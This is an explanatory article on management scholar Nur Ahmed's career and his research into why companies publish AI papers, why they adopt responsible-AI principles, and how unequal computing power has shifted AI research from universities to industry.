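# Nur Ahmed: career and research on who does AI research and why

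## Nur Ahmed's career and collaborators

Nur Ahmed is a management scholar who studies who carries out artificial intelligence (AI) research and why. He is an assistant professor at the University of Arkansas's Sam M. Walton College of Business and was previously a postdoctoral associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Throughout his work, he asks how firms can develop a technology such as AI in a way that benefits society and still keep a competitive advantage. Much of his evidence comes from counts based on large collections of research papers, patents and job advertisements, which he matches to the companies and universities behind them. He uses the matches to work out which organisations are gaining ground, what companies choose to make public, and how much of their research deals with AI's social effects.

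Ahmed's field is strategy, the branch of management research that tries to explain why some firms do better than their competitors and how they stay ahead. A company that pays for a discovery wants to profit from it, but the knowledge can spread to competitors. The company can keep the discovery secret, or it can patent it, which means describing it in public in return for a legal right to exclude others. It can also publish a paper, which brings no such right and which rivals can read for free. Strategy scholars call the firm's choice among these options its appropriation strategy. Ahmed is interested in what a company gets back when it gives knowledge away, especially recruits and outside capital.

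### From Samsung to Arkansas

Ahmed came to management from engineering. He took a degree in computer science, specialising in AI, and then worked as a software engineer for Samsung's research and development labs in Bangladesh, India and South Korea. He has said his time in corporate labs partly informs his research.

Ahmed did his PhD in strategy at Ivey Business School, part of Western University in Canada, under Jean-Philippe Vergne, who is now at University College London. He submitted the thesis in 2021 under the name Nuruddin Ahmed. It has two essays, one on why companies publish AI research and one on how access to computing power shapes who can do it. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) had already presented the second essay's argument in October 2020. The paper's acknowledgments include Neil Thompson, the MIT researcher whose group Ahmed later joined.

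By September 2021 Ahmed was a postdoctoral associate in MIT's Sloan School of Management and its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), according to a profile of his co-author Muntasir Wahed by the Sanghani Center (2021), an AI research centre at Virginia Tech. He still listed MIT as his affiliation in May 2024, when Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) released *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, a study of how much research companies do on AI's ethical, social and legal sides. He had moved to Arkansas by 16 December 2024, when the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of the study (Ahmed, 2024) that lists him as an assistant professor there and a digital fellow at MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy.

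Ahmed is now at Arkansas, where Walton College's *Walton Faculty Listing* showed him in March 2026 as an assistant professor in the department of Strategy, Entrepreneurship and Venture Innovation. His page at MIT FutureTech, Thompson's group, gives two different titles. The heading says "Affiliate Professor", but the sentence below it describes him as a postdoctoral associate. The heading fits his current position, and the sentence seems to date from before his move.

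The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and Stanford's AI Index both cited Ahmed's 2020 paper with Wahed. Since his move, *Nature* has featured him in two articles. He spoke in one about academics' need for public supercomputers and in the other about how far industry's spending on AI research exceeds academia's, according to the University of Arkansas article *Walton Professor Featured for Research on AI Development and Public Supercomputing*.

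### FutureTech and its funders

Thompson founded FutureTech in 2019. The group is part of CSAIL and the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, and it studies what drives progress in computing and AI and how that progress affects science and the economy. In one 2026 project, its researchers used data on 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 to examine whether leading developers have a proprietary "secret sauce" or simply use more computing power. In another, 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI. In its profile *Neil Thompson*, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy says the group has more than 110 researchers and has received over $25 million in funding since 2019. It lists Google, IBM, Amazon, Accenture and Microsoft among Thompson's research partners.

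Some of that money comes from companies. *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* discloses that Accenture, Microsoft and IBM support FutureTech. The other funders are the foundation Good Ventures, the National Science Foundation, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and an AI accelerator that MIT runs with the US Air Force. Ahmed's team wrote the article for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, turning its findings on industry's dominance into policy advice. The team says nobody paid for the article itself.

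This funding is notable because Ahmed studies the influence of large technology companies on research, and two of the funders, Microsoft and IBM, are among the companies he measures. His main findings show little sign of the funders' influence. His team concludes that a few companies hold too much of the field and that governments should pay to strengthen universities, a message that a technology company has no obvious reason to sponsor. He and Wahed had also reached much the same diagnosis in 2020, before he went to MIT. However, one of the proposed remedies is to provide academics and start-ups with cloud computing, which Microsoft sells. This overlap is relevant when judging the proposal, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

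### The people he works with

Muntasir Wahed co-wrote the computing power papers with Ahmed. He studied computer science at the University of Dhaka and then began a PhD at Virginia Tech under Ismini Lourentzou. He works on making machine learning systems more reliable, a specialism far from management. One of his topics is out-of-distribution detection, which he explained to the Sanghani Center using the example of a program that diagnoses a disease from X-rays. If an X-ray has features unlike anything in the training images, the program should mark it as unfamiliar instead of labeling it "disease" or "no disease".

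Wahed was still a doctoral student in 2023 and expected to graduate in autumn 2024. He later worked at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, where Lourentzou now runs PLAN Lab, which builds models that combine images and language. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and papers, Wahed is listed on the lab's page and has six papers dated between December 2024 and July 2025.

Neil Thompson joined Ahmed and Wahed for their 2023 article in *Science*. He has a doctorate in business and public policy from Berkeley and master's degrees in computer science, statistics and economics, and he was an assistant professor at MIT Sloan before he set up FutureTech. Ahmed often cites *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, one of Thompson's best-known papers, which examines how much AI's progress has depended on computing power.

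Ahmed has written with Nan Jia about why companies publish principles for responsible AI. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) trace the practice partly to competition for scientists, and they state that they contributed equally. Jia, the more senior of the two, has been at the University of Southern California since 2009 and a full professor of strategic management there since 2024. In her CV, Jia (2026) lists extensive work on companies' dealings with governments and, more recently, on AI in the workplace. She was an associate editor of the *Strategic Management Journal*, a leading journal in the field, from 2020 to 2025. She also helped develop a machine learning method for identifying AI patents.

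Ahmed wrote the study of responsible AI research with Amit Das, Kirsten Martin and Kawshik Banerjee. When it first appeared, Das was at the University of Oregon's business school, Martin was at Notre Dame's, and Banerjee was in the computer science department at RUET, an engineering university in Bangladesh. Ahmed and Das have since worked with Francisco Polidoro on a newer project about whether companies use scientific papers to get ahead of regulation. Their test case is the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

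### Main publications

*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a three-page article in *Science*, is the only one of Ahmed's main papers to have appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. The others are working papers or preprints, put online without waiting for a journal. This is common in management research, where review can take years, and the preprints have had many readers. The paper with Jia was still a working paper in February 2026, when her CV listed 28 journal articles but not this one.

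- **October 2020:** Ahmed and Wahed, *The De-democratization of AI*. Preprint.
- **2021:** Ahmed's doctoral thesis at Ivey, two essays on companies' AI research. Examined by the university, not a journal publication.
- **2022:** Ahmed, *Competitive Scientific Labor Market and Firm-Level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*. Working paper.
- **2023:** Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. Published in *Science*, a peer-reviewed journal.
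- **January 2024:** Ahmed and Jia, *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*. Working paper.
- **May 2024, revised January 2026:** Ahmed and colleagues, *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*. Preprint.
- **2026:** Ahmed, Polidoro and Das, *Scientific Publications as Proactive Regulatory Strategy*. Working paper.

Numbers in unpublished work can change between versions, so it is useful to check which version a number comes from. In the 2026 revision of the responsible AI study, the share of AI-publishing companies that also publish on responsible AI is about three times the figure in Ahmed's 2024 summary.

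### Deep learning and what it needs

Nearly all of these papers start from the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large datasets. A neural network is a large collection of units that each do a simple calculation. A unit multiplies its inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ by adjustable weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, adds up the results and another adjustable number *b*, and applies a fixed function *f* to the total. Its output, *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), then goes to the next layer.

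Training sets the network's weights. In the simplest case, researchers run the network on examples with known answers, measure how wrong its output is, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this millions of times or more. With this method, nobody has to write rules for what a diseased lung looks like on an X-ray.

The basic idea of deep learning is decades old. Ahmed and Wahed date its breakthrough to 2012, when the winners of ImageNet, an image recognition contest, showed how well a deep network could perform when trained on graphics processing units (GPUs). Manufacturers had developed these chips for video games and animation, but GPUs can also do the many simultaneous multiplications that training a network requires. Since then, a group that wants to work at the front of the field has needed data, computing power and human capital, meaning skilled researchers,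 according to the Brookings article.

Data comes first because a larger network needs more examples to learn from. Large models train on billions or trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Big technology companies collect data as a by-product of serving customers. To show the scale, the Brookings article cites the roughly 100 billion messages people sent each day on WhatsApp in 2020, an odd example because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company can't read them. Universities can download much of the public web, so the companies' advantage is probably greater for data on how people behave than for ordinary text.

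The cost of AI research has risen most visibly in computing power, or compute. According to Ahmed and Wahed, the compute that AI researchers used doubled about every two years up to 2011, in line with the general improvement in chips. From 2012 it doubled every 3.4 months, which raised annual growth from 1.4-fold to more than 11-fold. The 3.4-month figure comes from a 2018 analysis, so it isn't a guide to today's pace. To show what this meant for a university, Ahmed and Wahed compare the cost of training AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind lab that taught itself the board game Go, with the budget of Carnegie Mellon University's robotics lab, the largest in the world. Training the program cost an estimated $35 million, while the lab's annual budget was $90 million.

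Of the inputs to deep learning research, skilled people are the one that money buys least reliably. Researchers still don't fully understand why deep learning works as well as it does, and much of the skill lies in knowing what to try next when a training run goes badly. Little of this is in textbooks, so people learn it through a PhD or years of practice. Ahmed and Jia put the average length of a doctorate at five to six years, which meant universities could not quickly train more scientists when demand rose sharply. A company can order more chips, but it mostly has to hire deep learning scientists away from other employers, and they can ask for things other than a higher salary.

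## How competition for AI scientists affects what firms publish and promise

AI scientists ask employers for permission to publish, which is awkward for the employers because rivals can read the papers too. Companies in many knowledge-intensive industries had been publishing less for about two decades, but in AI they published more. Ahmed set out to explain why in the first essay of his thesis.

His answer is that companies publish AI research partly in order to recruit. The argument has four steps:

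1. Scientists want to publish. They value recognition from other researchers and the freedom to choose their own questions, so money alone doesn't win them over. Ahmed and Jia quote Chris Nicholson, the head of a deep learning company, who warned that recruiters offering "lots of money and zero peer recognition" would not get far.
2. AI scientists are scarce. When Ahmed and Jia compared US advertisements for deep learning jobs that require a PhD with the number of new AI doctorates each year, they found a large shortfall. In 2015 Uber alone hired 50 AI scientists away from Carnegie Mellon.
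3. Scarcity gives scientists bargaining power. An employer that can't easily replace someone has to meet more of that person's terms.
4. A company that needs scientists therefore publishes more of its research, and accepts that rivals will learn something from it.

Pay is good evidence of the scarcity. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US census data on jobs and earnings for 42,000 AI researchers. Annual earnings for the top 1% in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars, while those for the top 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000. These figures support the second and third steps but are weak evidence for the first, since a firm could also pay a high salary to get a scientist to give up publishing.

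### Job advertisements and papers

Ahmed tested the argument using about a million papers by AI firms and about 200 million US job advertisements collected by Burning Glass Technologies. He found that when a company advertised more AI jobs, it later published more AI papers. The link was stronger for jobs that required a PhD, which fits his explanation because people with doctorates are the hardest to replace.

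He developed the essay into a working paper that analyzed 1.1 million publications. In *The Big Reveal* (2022), a version he presented at a seminar that July, he reported that extra hiring led a company to publish more papers only in the fields where it was hiring. For example, a company looking for computer vision specialists would publish more on computer vision but not on AI in general.

A company that decides to invest in AI will both hire more scientists and write more papers, even if it never thinks of papers as a recruiting tool. Ahmed tries to account for this by using differences in AI exposure, roughly how much AI matters to a company's business. He assumes that exposure makes a company want more AI scientists but doesn't directly affect its papers. If so, any extra papers from the more exposed companies must come from their hiring. The assumption is open to doubt because a company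 whose business depends on AI has its own reasons to do AI research, and will publish some of it whatever the state of the job market.

This method doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. Companies that advertise for scientists usually hire some, and scientists write papers. The extra papers would then appear in the fields where the company was hiring, as Ahmed found, without any bargaining. A sharper test would look at companies that advertised but failed to fill the jobs. If they also published more, that would suggest they were using papers to attract people.

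What companies choose to publish is better evidence of a deliberate strategy. In a later version, *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Ahmed used machine learning to assess the commercial value of papers and found that companies published their less commercially valuable work. This lets scientists build a reputation while the company gives less away. In the 2022 version, he had also checked for patent-paper pairs, where a company describes the same project in a patent and a paper. The shortage of scientists did not increase the number of these pairs, so the extra papers weren't simply by-products of patented inventions.

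The abstracts of both versions give the direction of these effects but not their size, so recruitment could explain much or little of the growth in corporate AI papers.

### Hiring and responsible AI principles

Ahmed and Jia apply the same reasoning to companies' public promises. AI scientists are among the strongest advocates of responsible AI principles, but their employers often worry that these principles will cost money, delay products or limit what they can sell. If scientists have bargaining power, the companies that need them most should be the most likely to adopt the principles despite these worries.

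Nobody had a full list of such principles, so six research assistants searched the web for them, company by company, across 8,734 firms that had an AI patent or had advertised at least five AI jobs in 2019. They used archived web pages to find when each statement first appeared. They found principles from 125 firms, published between 2018 and 2022. They counted only statements in English on a company's own site, so they probably missed some.

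Ahmed and Jia began with 1,828 firms, essentially those with AI patents, of which 4.65% had principles. Their statistical tests use only the 496 with the necessary financial data. For each factor, they estimated how the odds of having principles changed with a one-unit increase, allowing for company size, revenue, research spending and industry. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed.

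| Factor | Change in odds per unit | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers published | +30% | 0.001 |
| Advertised AI jobs requiring a PhD | +22% | 0.004 |
| Of these, deep learning jobs | +22% | 0.016 |
| Of these, other AI jobs | +6% | 0.576 |
| Papers written with universities | +28% | below 0.001 |
| Scientists hired from departments strong in responsible AI | +19% | 0.083 |
| AI patents | about 0 | 0.700 |

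A 22% increase in the odds is a small change in percentage points here, because few firms had principles. The odds are the chance that a firm has principles divided by the chance that it doesn't. About 1.4% of all 8,734 firms had them, and a 22% increase in the odds would raise that to about 1.7%. Among firms with AI patents, the same increase would raise the share from 4.65% to about 5.6%. A ten-unit difference in hiring, however, would multiply the odds by about seven and raise 4.65% to roughly 26%.

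The meaning of one unit is less clear. Ahmed and Jia say they counted each firm's advertisements for AI jobs requiring a PhD, took the logarithm and averaged it over three years. With natural logarithms, one unit would mean about 2.7 times as many advertisements. But the highest value in their data is 17.1, which would require one company to post about 27 million of these advertisements a year. The numbers make more sense if the variable is the sum of three yearly logarithms. The top company would then have posted about 300 a year, and one unit would mean about 40% more advertisements each year.

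Ahmed and Jia interpret the deep learning results as a sign of bargaining power, since deep learning scientists were the hardest to find. But the link is no stronger for deep learning jobs than for AI jobs as a whole, so their argument depends on the weak result for other AI jobs. A clear result for deep learning jobs and an unclear one for other AI jobs don't prove that the two differ, especially with so few adopters in the data.

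The two university results are meant to give better evidence about the cause. Most discussion of responsible AI takes place in universities, so scientists who work with academics, or who trained in departments where the subject is prominent, should care about it more. The evidence on training is weaker because the measure multiplies the number of scientists a company hired by a score for the departments they came from. A company that hires many scientists will therefore score highly almost regardless of where they trained.

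### Do scientists cause the promises?

Ahmed and Jia's results are correlations, and other explanations are possible. For example, companies that do a lot of AI research may become more aware of the harm it can do. Ahmed and Jia tested this by including research output and deep learning hiring in the same model, and report that only hiring remained significant. This is some evidence against that explanation, but companies that publish a lot also tend to hire a lot, so a regression can't easily separate the two in a sample of this size.

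They also point to the lack of a link with patents. Inventors who turn research into products have reason to think about its risks too, but they have not campaigned for principles as scientists have. This suggests that having scientists who push for principles is what matters. However, almost every company in the sample had at least one AI patent, so the comparison can't show how patenting companies differ from the rest. Public attention, which the study doesn't measure, is another possible cause, because the companies that recruit the most AI scientists are often the ones that journalists and politicians watch most closely.

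Ahmed and Jia record whether a company has published principles, which doesn't show that it follows them. They also found the statements very similar, with the same themes of privacy, transparency, fairness and bias. This is a problem for the public, and it weakens the recruiting argument, because scientists have little reason to choose one company over another if all of them promise much the same thing. A company with no published principles might still put people off.

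Ahmed and Jia give examples of firms acting on their ethics commitments and of firms cutting back on them. In October 2018 Google gave up the chance to win a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with its new AI principles. Its employees had earlier protested against Project Maven, which used machine learning on drone footage. Later, many companies cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs, which suggests that they considered the work dispensable.

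### Scientists who move to industry publish less

Two studies from 2026 follow individual researchers, which isn't possible with Ahmed's company-level data. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used decisions by ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes its reviews. They compared authors whose first submission was accepted with authors whose papers were rejected, giving more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled the accepted ones.

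Having a paper accepted at the conference raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after a year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Companies pay between $5,000 and $100,000 to sponsor the conference, where they have booths and often hold recruiting events. Acceptance made students and postdocs slightly more likely to join one of that year's smaller sponsors, but no more likely to join a company that sponsored only in other years, which suggests that meeting recruiters at the conference matters.

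These results show that companies use scientists' papers to decide whom to hire. Ahmed claims that companies use their own papers to persuade scientists to join them. The two ideas fit together well, since presenting at conferences makes a company visible to the scientists it wants to hire, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

Researchers' output after they move to industry is harder to reconcile with Ahmed's account. Miserocchi and colleagues compared researchers who joined the six companies with those who took tenure-track university jobs. Five years later, the company researchers were publishing about 57% fewer papers overall and 46% fewer on AI. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left universities for industry with people who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry published about 65% fewer papers and received over six times as many patents,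 though the starting number was low. They also earned 63% more.

Hiring can still increase the number of papers a company publishes. If it recruits ten scientists and each writes half as many papers as before, the company publishes more, but fewer papers are published overall. Scientists may also use their bargaining power mainly to choose among companies, so that a lab with generous publishing rules attracts more of them than a stricter one, even if both are stricter than a university. But the size of the drop suggests that many scientists will give up much of their publishing for more money, better equipment or more interesting problems. The first step of Ahmed's argument therefore seems too strong if it means that scientists insist on publishing. It seems more plausible as a claim that publishing is one benefit among several.

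### When leading labs restrict publication

Most of this evidence comes from before the current race to sell large AI models. Since then, some leading labs have become more secretive. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing papers, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, according to Investing.com's *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

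If publishing helps a lab keep its scientists, DeepMind's tighter publishing rules should have made keeping them harder. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks where researchers work, showing a worsening flow of talent at DeepMind. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who had left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers suggested that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's main attractions.

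The timing fits, but DeepMind had other problems. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described employee protests and a Gemini model that was months late, a delay some people inside the company blamed partly on low morale. OpenAI would also be an odd choice for someone who left to publish. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues counted papers led by researchers at 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. They found that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more. More than half of the companies had never led a paper, 许 (2026) reported in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"). The count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now use to present their work.

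Commenting on the unicorn study, Ahmed said that drug companies can protect published findings with patents, while AI companies often gain little from disclosing theirs. This is consistent with his argument, which always held that publishing helps a company recruit but also helps its rivals. As AI research becomes more valuable commercially, the benefit to rivals can outweigh the recruiting benefit even if scientists are as scarce as ever. DeepMind's embargo, which Fortune says applies to some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI, also fits his finding that companies hold back their most valuable work.

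The argument could then explain any outcome, since more publishing can be attributed to scientists' bargaining power and less publishing to the value of secrecy. To test it, researchers would need to measure both at the same labs, for instance by checking whether a lab that tightens its publication rules has to pay more to hire the same people.

Scientists may also be using their bargaining power on matters other than publishing. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, October 2026) described elite researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic leading a revolt within their own companies. If labs can restrict papers but still have to listen to their researchers on other matters, Ahmed and Jia's argument about promises may hold up better than the original argument about publishing.

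## Computing power and industry's growing share of AI research

Ahmed and Wahed use the term "compute divide" for unequal access to computing power, chiefly between large firms, which have more of it, and universities outside the elite. In their 2020 paper, they argue that this divide has set many universities back at the field's leading conferences. Their evidence that deep learning favored large firms and top universities is fairly strong, but their evidence that computing power was the reason is weaker.

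### Comparing AI with the rest of computer science

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, so conference papers are a good record of who leads the field. Ahmed and Wahed collected 171,394 papers from 57 leading conferences between 2000 and 2019 and used the authors' affiliations to identify the companies and universities behind them. They counted a paper for a group, such as large firms or top universities, if at least one author belonged to it, so a paper by researchers from Google and Stanford counts for both groups.

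Companies' share of papers at AI conferences rose after 2012, but companies might have been publishing more throughout computer science. To isolate the effect of deep learning, Ahmed and Wahed estimated what would have happened without it. They used the 2012 ImageNet contest as the dividing line because its result surprised the field, so companies and universities could hardly have prepared for it. For comparison, they used areas that deep learning had affected much less, such as software engineering and mobile computing.

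Their method, generalized synthetic control, works roughly like this:

1. Find the trends over time that the 47 non-AI conferences share.
2. Use the years before 2012 to estimate how strongly each of the ten AI conferences followed those trends.
3. Project each AI conference forward from 2012 as if it had continued to follow them in the same way.
4. Subtract the projection from the actual number of papers. The average difference is the estimated effect of deep learning.

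The projected number of papers from a group at conference *i* in year *t* is *α*ᵢ + *η*ₜ + *λ*ᵢ*f*ₜ + *βx*ᵢₜ. *α*ᵢ is the conference's usual level, *η*ₜ is a change common to all conferences that year, *f*ₜ stands for the shared trends, and *λ*ᵢ is how strongly the conference follows them. The last term adjusts for *x*ᵢₜ, the total number of papers at the conference that year.

The table shows the estimated change in papers per conference per year. The last column divides credit for each paper among its authors and their affiliations.

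| Group | Counting every paper in full | Dividing the credit |
|---|---|---|
| 46 large technology firms | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

These effects are large relative to average output. Across all 57 conferences, the technology firms averaged 23 papers per conference per year, and universities ranked 201–300 averaged 20. The firms' gain grew from very little before 2014 to about 180 extra papers per conference in 2019. The paper's results table and introduction both put the loss for universities ranked 201–300 at 14 papers, but one passage puts it at 8.

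The projection adjusts for the size of each conference, so "14 fewer" means 14 fewer than Ahmed and Wahed would expect at a conference that big. Because AI conferences grew quickly in these years, a university could publish more papers than before and still show a loss.

Companies gained mostly through joint papers with universities, which rose by 41 per conference per year, while papers written only by company researchers rose by 8. Of the 41 additional joint papers, 26 involved a top-50 university and only 4 involved one ranked 301–500. This helps explain why dividing the credit for each paper among its authors halves the gains of top-ranked universities. Dividing the credit also shows losses among universities ranked 51–200, whose researchers appeared on about as many papers as expected but made up a smaller share of the authors.

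Ahmed and Wahed checked the method by pretending that the breakthrough had come in 2009, and by applying it to software engineering conferences. They found no effect in either case. Their main results were similar when they used university rankings from 2011, before deep learning could have influenced them.

Companies may have moved researchers into AI from other fields, which would lower their share of papers at the non-AI conferences used for comparison and exaggerate their gains in AI. But their share stayed fairly stable at most of those conferences, so this probably explains only a small part of the result.

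### Was computing power the reason?

The comparison shows that deep learning changed who publishes AI research, but not why, because deep learning also made data and skilled scientists more valuable, and large companies had advantages in both. To look for evidence of computing power's role, Ahmed and Wahed analyzed the abstracts of papers at AAAI, a leading AI conference, from 2012 to 2018.

They scored each term by how often it appears in an abstract, multiplied by log(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of abstracts and *n* is the number that contain the term. This gives little weight to terms that appear in most abstracts. Large firms scored highest on deep learning terms, and both firms and top universities mentioned GPUs more than lower-ranked universities did. The lower-ranked universities wrote more about older methods, such as support vector machines, and about computational cost. A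 shortage of computing power would produce this pattern, but so would researchers continuing to use the older methods they had trained in.

Ahmed and Wahed also compared the number of papers with the computing power used by the best-known AI models each year. After 2012, more computing power was associated with many more papers from firms, slightly more from top universities and fewer from those ranked below 100. But their measure of computing power has only one value per year for the whole field, so anything else that grew over the same period, such as salaries for AI scientists, could produce the same result.

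Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, give more direct evidence. They examined the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, another leading AI conference. Teams with industry authors used hardware about five times as powerful as other teams' hardware. Academic-only teams also lost more ground in machine learning topics where abstracts increasingly mentioned computing. The study isn't fully independent of Ahmed's work, since Thompson is a co-author and Ahmed is thanked for discussions.

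A later study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), found that projects with more GPU power were more likely to appear at top venues. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The finding is evidence for a compute divide, although well-equipped labs may also have more experienced staff. Besiroglu and colleagues also attribute the gap partly to a shortage of engineers who can run large computing clusters and partly to academics' wider range of interests.

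### Industry's share of people, papers and models

In a 2023 article in *Science*, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson look beyond conference papers and track industry's share of the inputs and outputs of AI research.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs entering industry | 21% (2004) | Almost 70% (2020) |
| Leading conference papers with an industry author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
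| Industry's share of the ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Time that industry, alone or with universities, led on benchmarks | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

The PhD figures cover North American universities, and the benchmark figures cover 20 standard tests of AI systems. Industry's share of papers rose much less than its share of the largest models. Academics can still publish on many subjects without a large model, but few can afford to build one.

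According to the article, industry's image-classification models were on average 29 times bigger than academic ones in 2021. Size here means the number of parameters, mainly a network's weights, which is a rough guide to the computing power used. In its press release, the University of Arkansas applies the figure more broadly, to the largest AI models in general.

The article also compares more than $340 billion of industry spending worldwide in 2021 with $1.5 billion from US government agencies outside defense. This comparison is easy to misread because the industry figure covers all investment in AI, not just research. The article's estimate for Europe is a more even comparison, with companies providing 67% of AI investment and the public sector 33%.

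Industry still builds most leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%) on their own, while universities produced one alone and five with companies. The list includes models chosen for their influence or performance as well as their size, so the share isn't directly comparable with the 96% in *Science*.

The movement of PhDs into industry may have slowed or reversed. According to an online summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the number of new AI PhDs in the US and Canada rose by 22% between 2022 and 2024, and the new graduates took jobs in academia, not industry, so the 70% figure is a poor guide to where graduates go now.

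### What researchers say they lack

A 2022 survey suggests that computing power may not be the main obstacle for academics. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, surveyed more than 500 US AI researchers, about two-thirds of them academics. If the budget for their current project doubled, 52% said they would first hire more people, while only about a fifth would first buy computing power. Respondents also said they abandoned projects more often for lack of data or researchers than for lack of computing power.

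Gelles and colleagues found that academics and industry researchers reported using similar amounts of computing power, measured in GPU-hours, on their most demanding projects. This doesn't necessarily contradict the fivefold hardware gap that Besiroglu and colleagues found, because GPU-hours don't account for the speed of the chips. An hour on an old GPU counts the same as an hour on a new one, even if the new one does several times as much work. Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that academics may have been using cheaper, slower chips.

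The survey may also miss the people most affected by the compute divide. Its academic respondents came from a list of authors who had published at leading AI venues, so researchers who couldn't publish there for lack of equipment were less likely to be asked. Others may have changed their plans so that computing power no longer limited them. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". This choice is consistent with Ahmed and Wahed's finding that lower-ranked universities worked more on older methods.

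Academics were more likely than industry researchers to say that their need for computing power had grown faster than their access to it. The heaviest users worried most about the future, especially those in universities. The survey suggests that computing power limits researchers who work with very large models, but not most AI researchers. The number working with very large models has probably grown since the survey, which took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

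### Could cheap models catch up?

Thompson has since argued that the advantage of spending more may eventually shrink. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer with a fixed training budget of $1,000, whose models are the "meek" ones, with a developer whose spending grows every year.

The argument starts from a formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

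*L* = 1.7 + 1070 × *C*^(−0.155)

*C* is the computing power used in training. No amount of it can bring the loss below 1.7, and each tenfold increase removes only about 30% of the loss above that level. Better chips and algorithms multiply the effective computing power that $1,000 buys by about 3.9 each year. The richer developer gets these improvements too and increases its spending 3.6-fold each year, so its effective computing power grows about 14-fold annually.

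At first the richer developer pulls ahead. With these numbers, the gap in loss peaks a little over three years after the two developers start out equal, then narrows because the leader has less and less left to gain. Under an older estimate of how loss responds to computing power, the gap peaks at about ten years.

The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues found that models that are cheap to run have been catching up with the best ones, but their data on models that are cheap to train were inconclusive, and that gap may be steady or growing. The calculation also assumes that everyone benefits from better algorithms. If labs keep more of their methods secret, as DeepMind has reportedly begun to do, developers with small budgets will improve more slowly.

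*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Thompson's group, limits the argument further. It shows that the gap always closes eventually on a measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of one-hour tasks a model completes. On a measure with no maximum, such as the length of the longest task a model can complete, the gap can last forever. Under fairly general conditions, it closes only if performance grows more slowly than log(log *C*), an extremely slow rate.

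How these results bear on the compute divide depends on what universities need models for. A cheap model that comes close to the best one would be enough for many studies of how AI behaves. Getting a paper into a top conference is harder, since it often has to beat the best existing result. Fogelson and colleagues note that when rewards depend on rank, the developer with more computing power may keep winning even as the difference in performance becomes tiny.

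### Ahmed's proposals and the national AI resource

In *Science*, Ahmed and his co-authors say that universities need enough capacity to audit industry's models or build alternatives in the public interest. Ahmed does not think universities should do a fixed share of AI research. He and his co-authors doubt that AI can settle into the usual division of labor, where universities do basic research and companies develop applications, because the same work often serves both purposes. For example, Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and the company put it to use almost immediately.

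His team's proposals cover each of the things that AI research needs:

- **Computing power:** public cloud computing for academics and, in the Brookings article, for start-ups. Ahmed told *Nature* that academics could train models as large as industry's only with access to machines like Frontier, a US government supercomputer.
- **Data:** public datasets, especially on subjects with no immediate commercial value.
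- **People:** money to keep leading researchers in universities, as the Canada Research Chairs program does, and easier immigration for AI specialists.
- **Access:** the right and the resources for outside experts to examine the most important industry systems.

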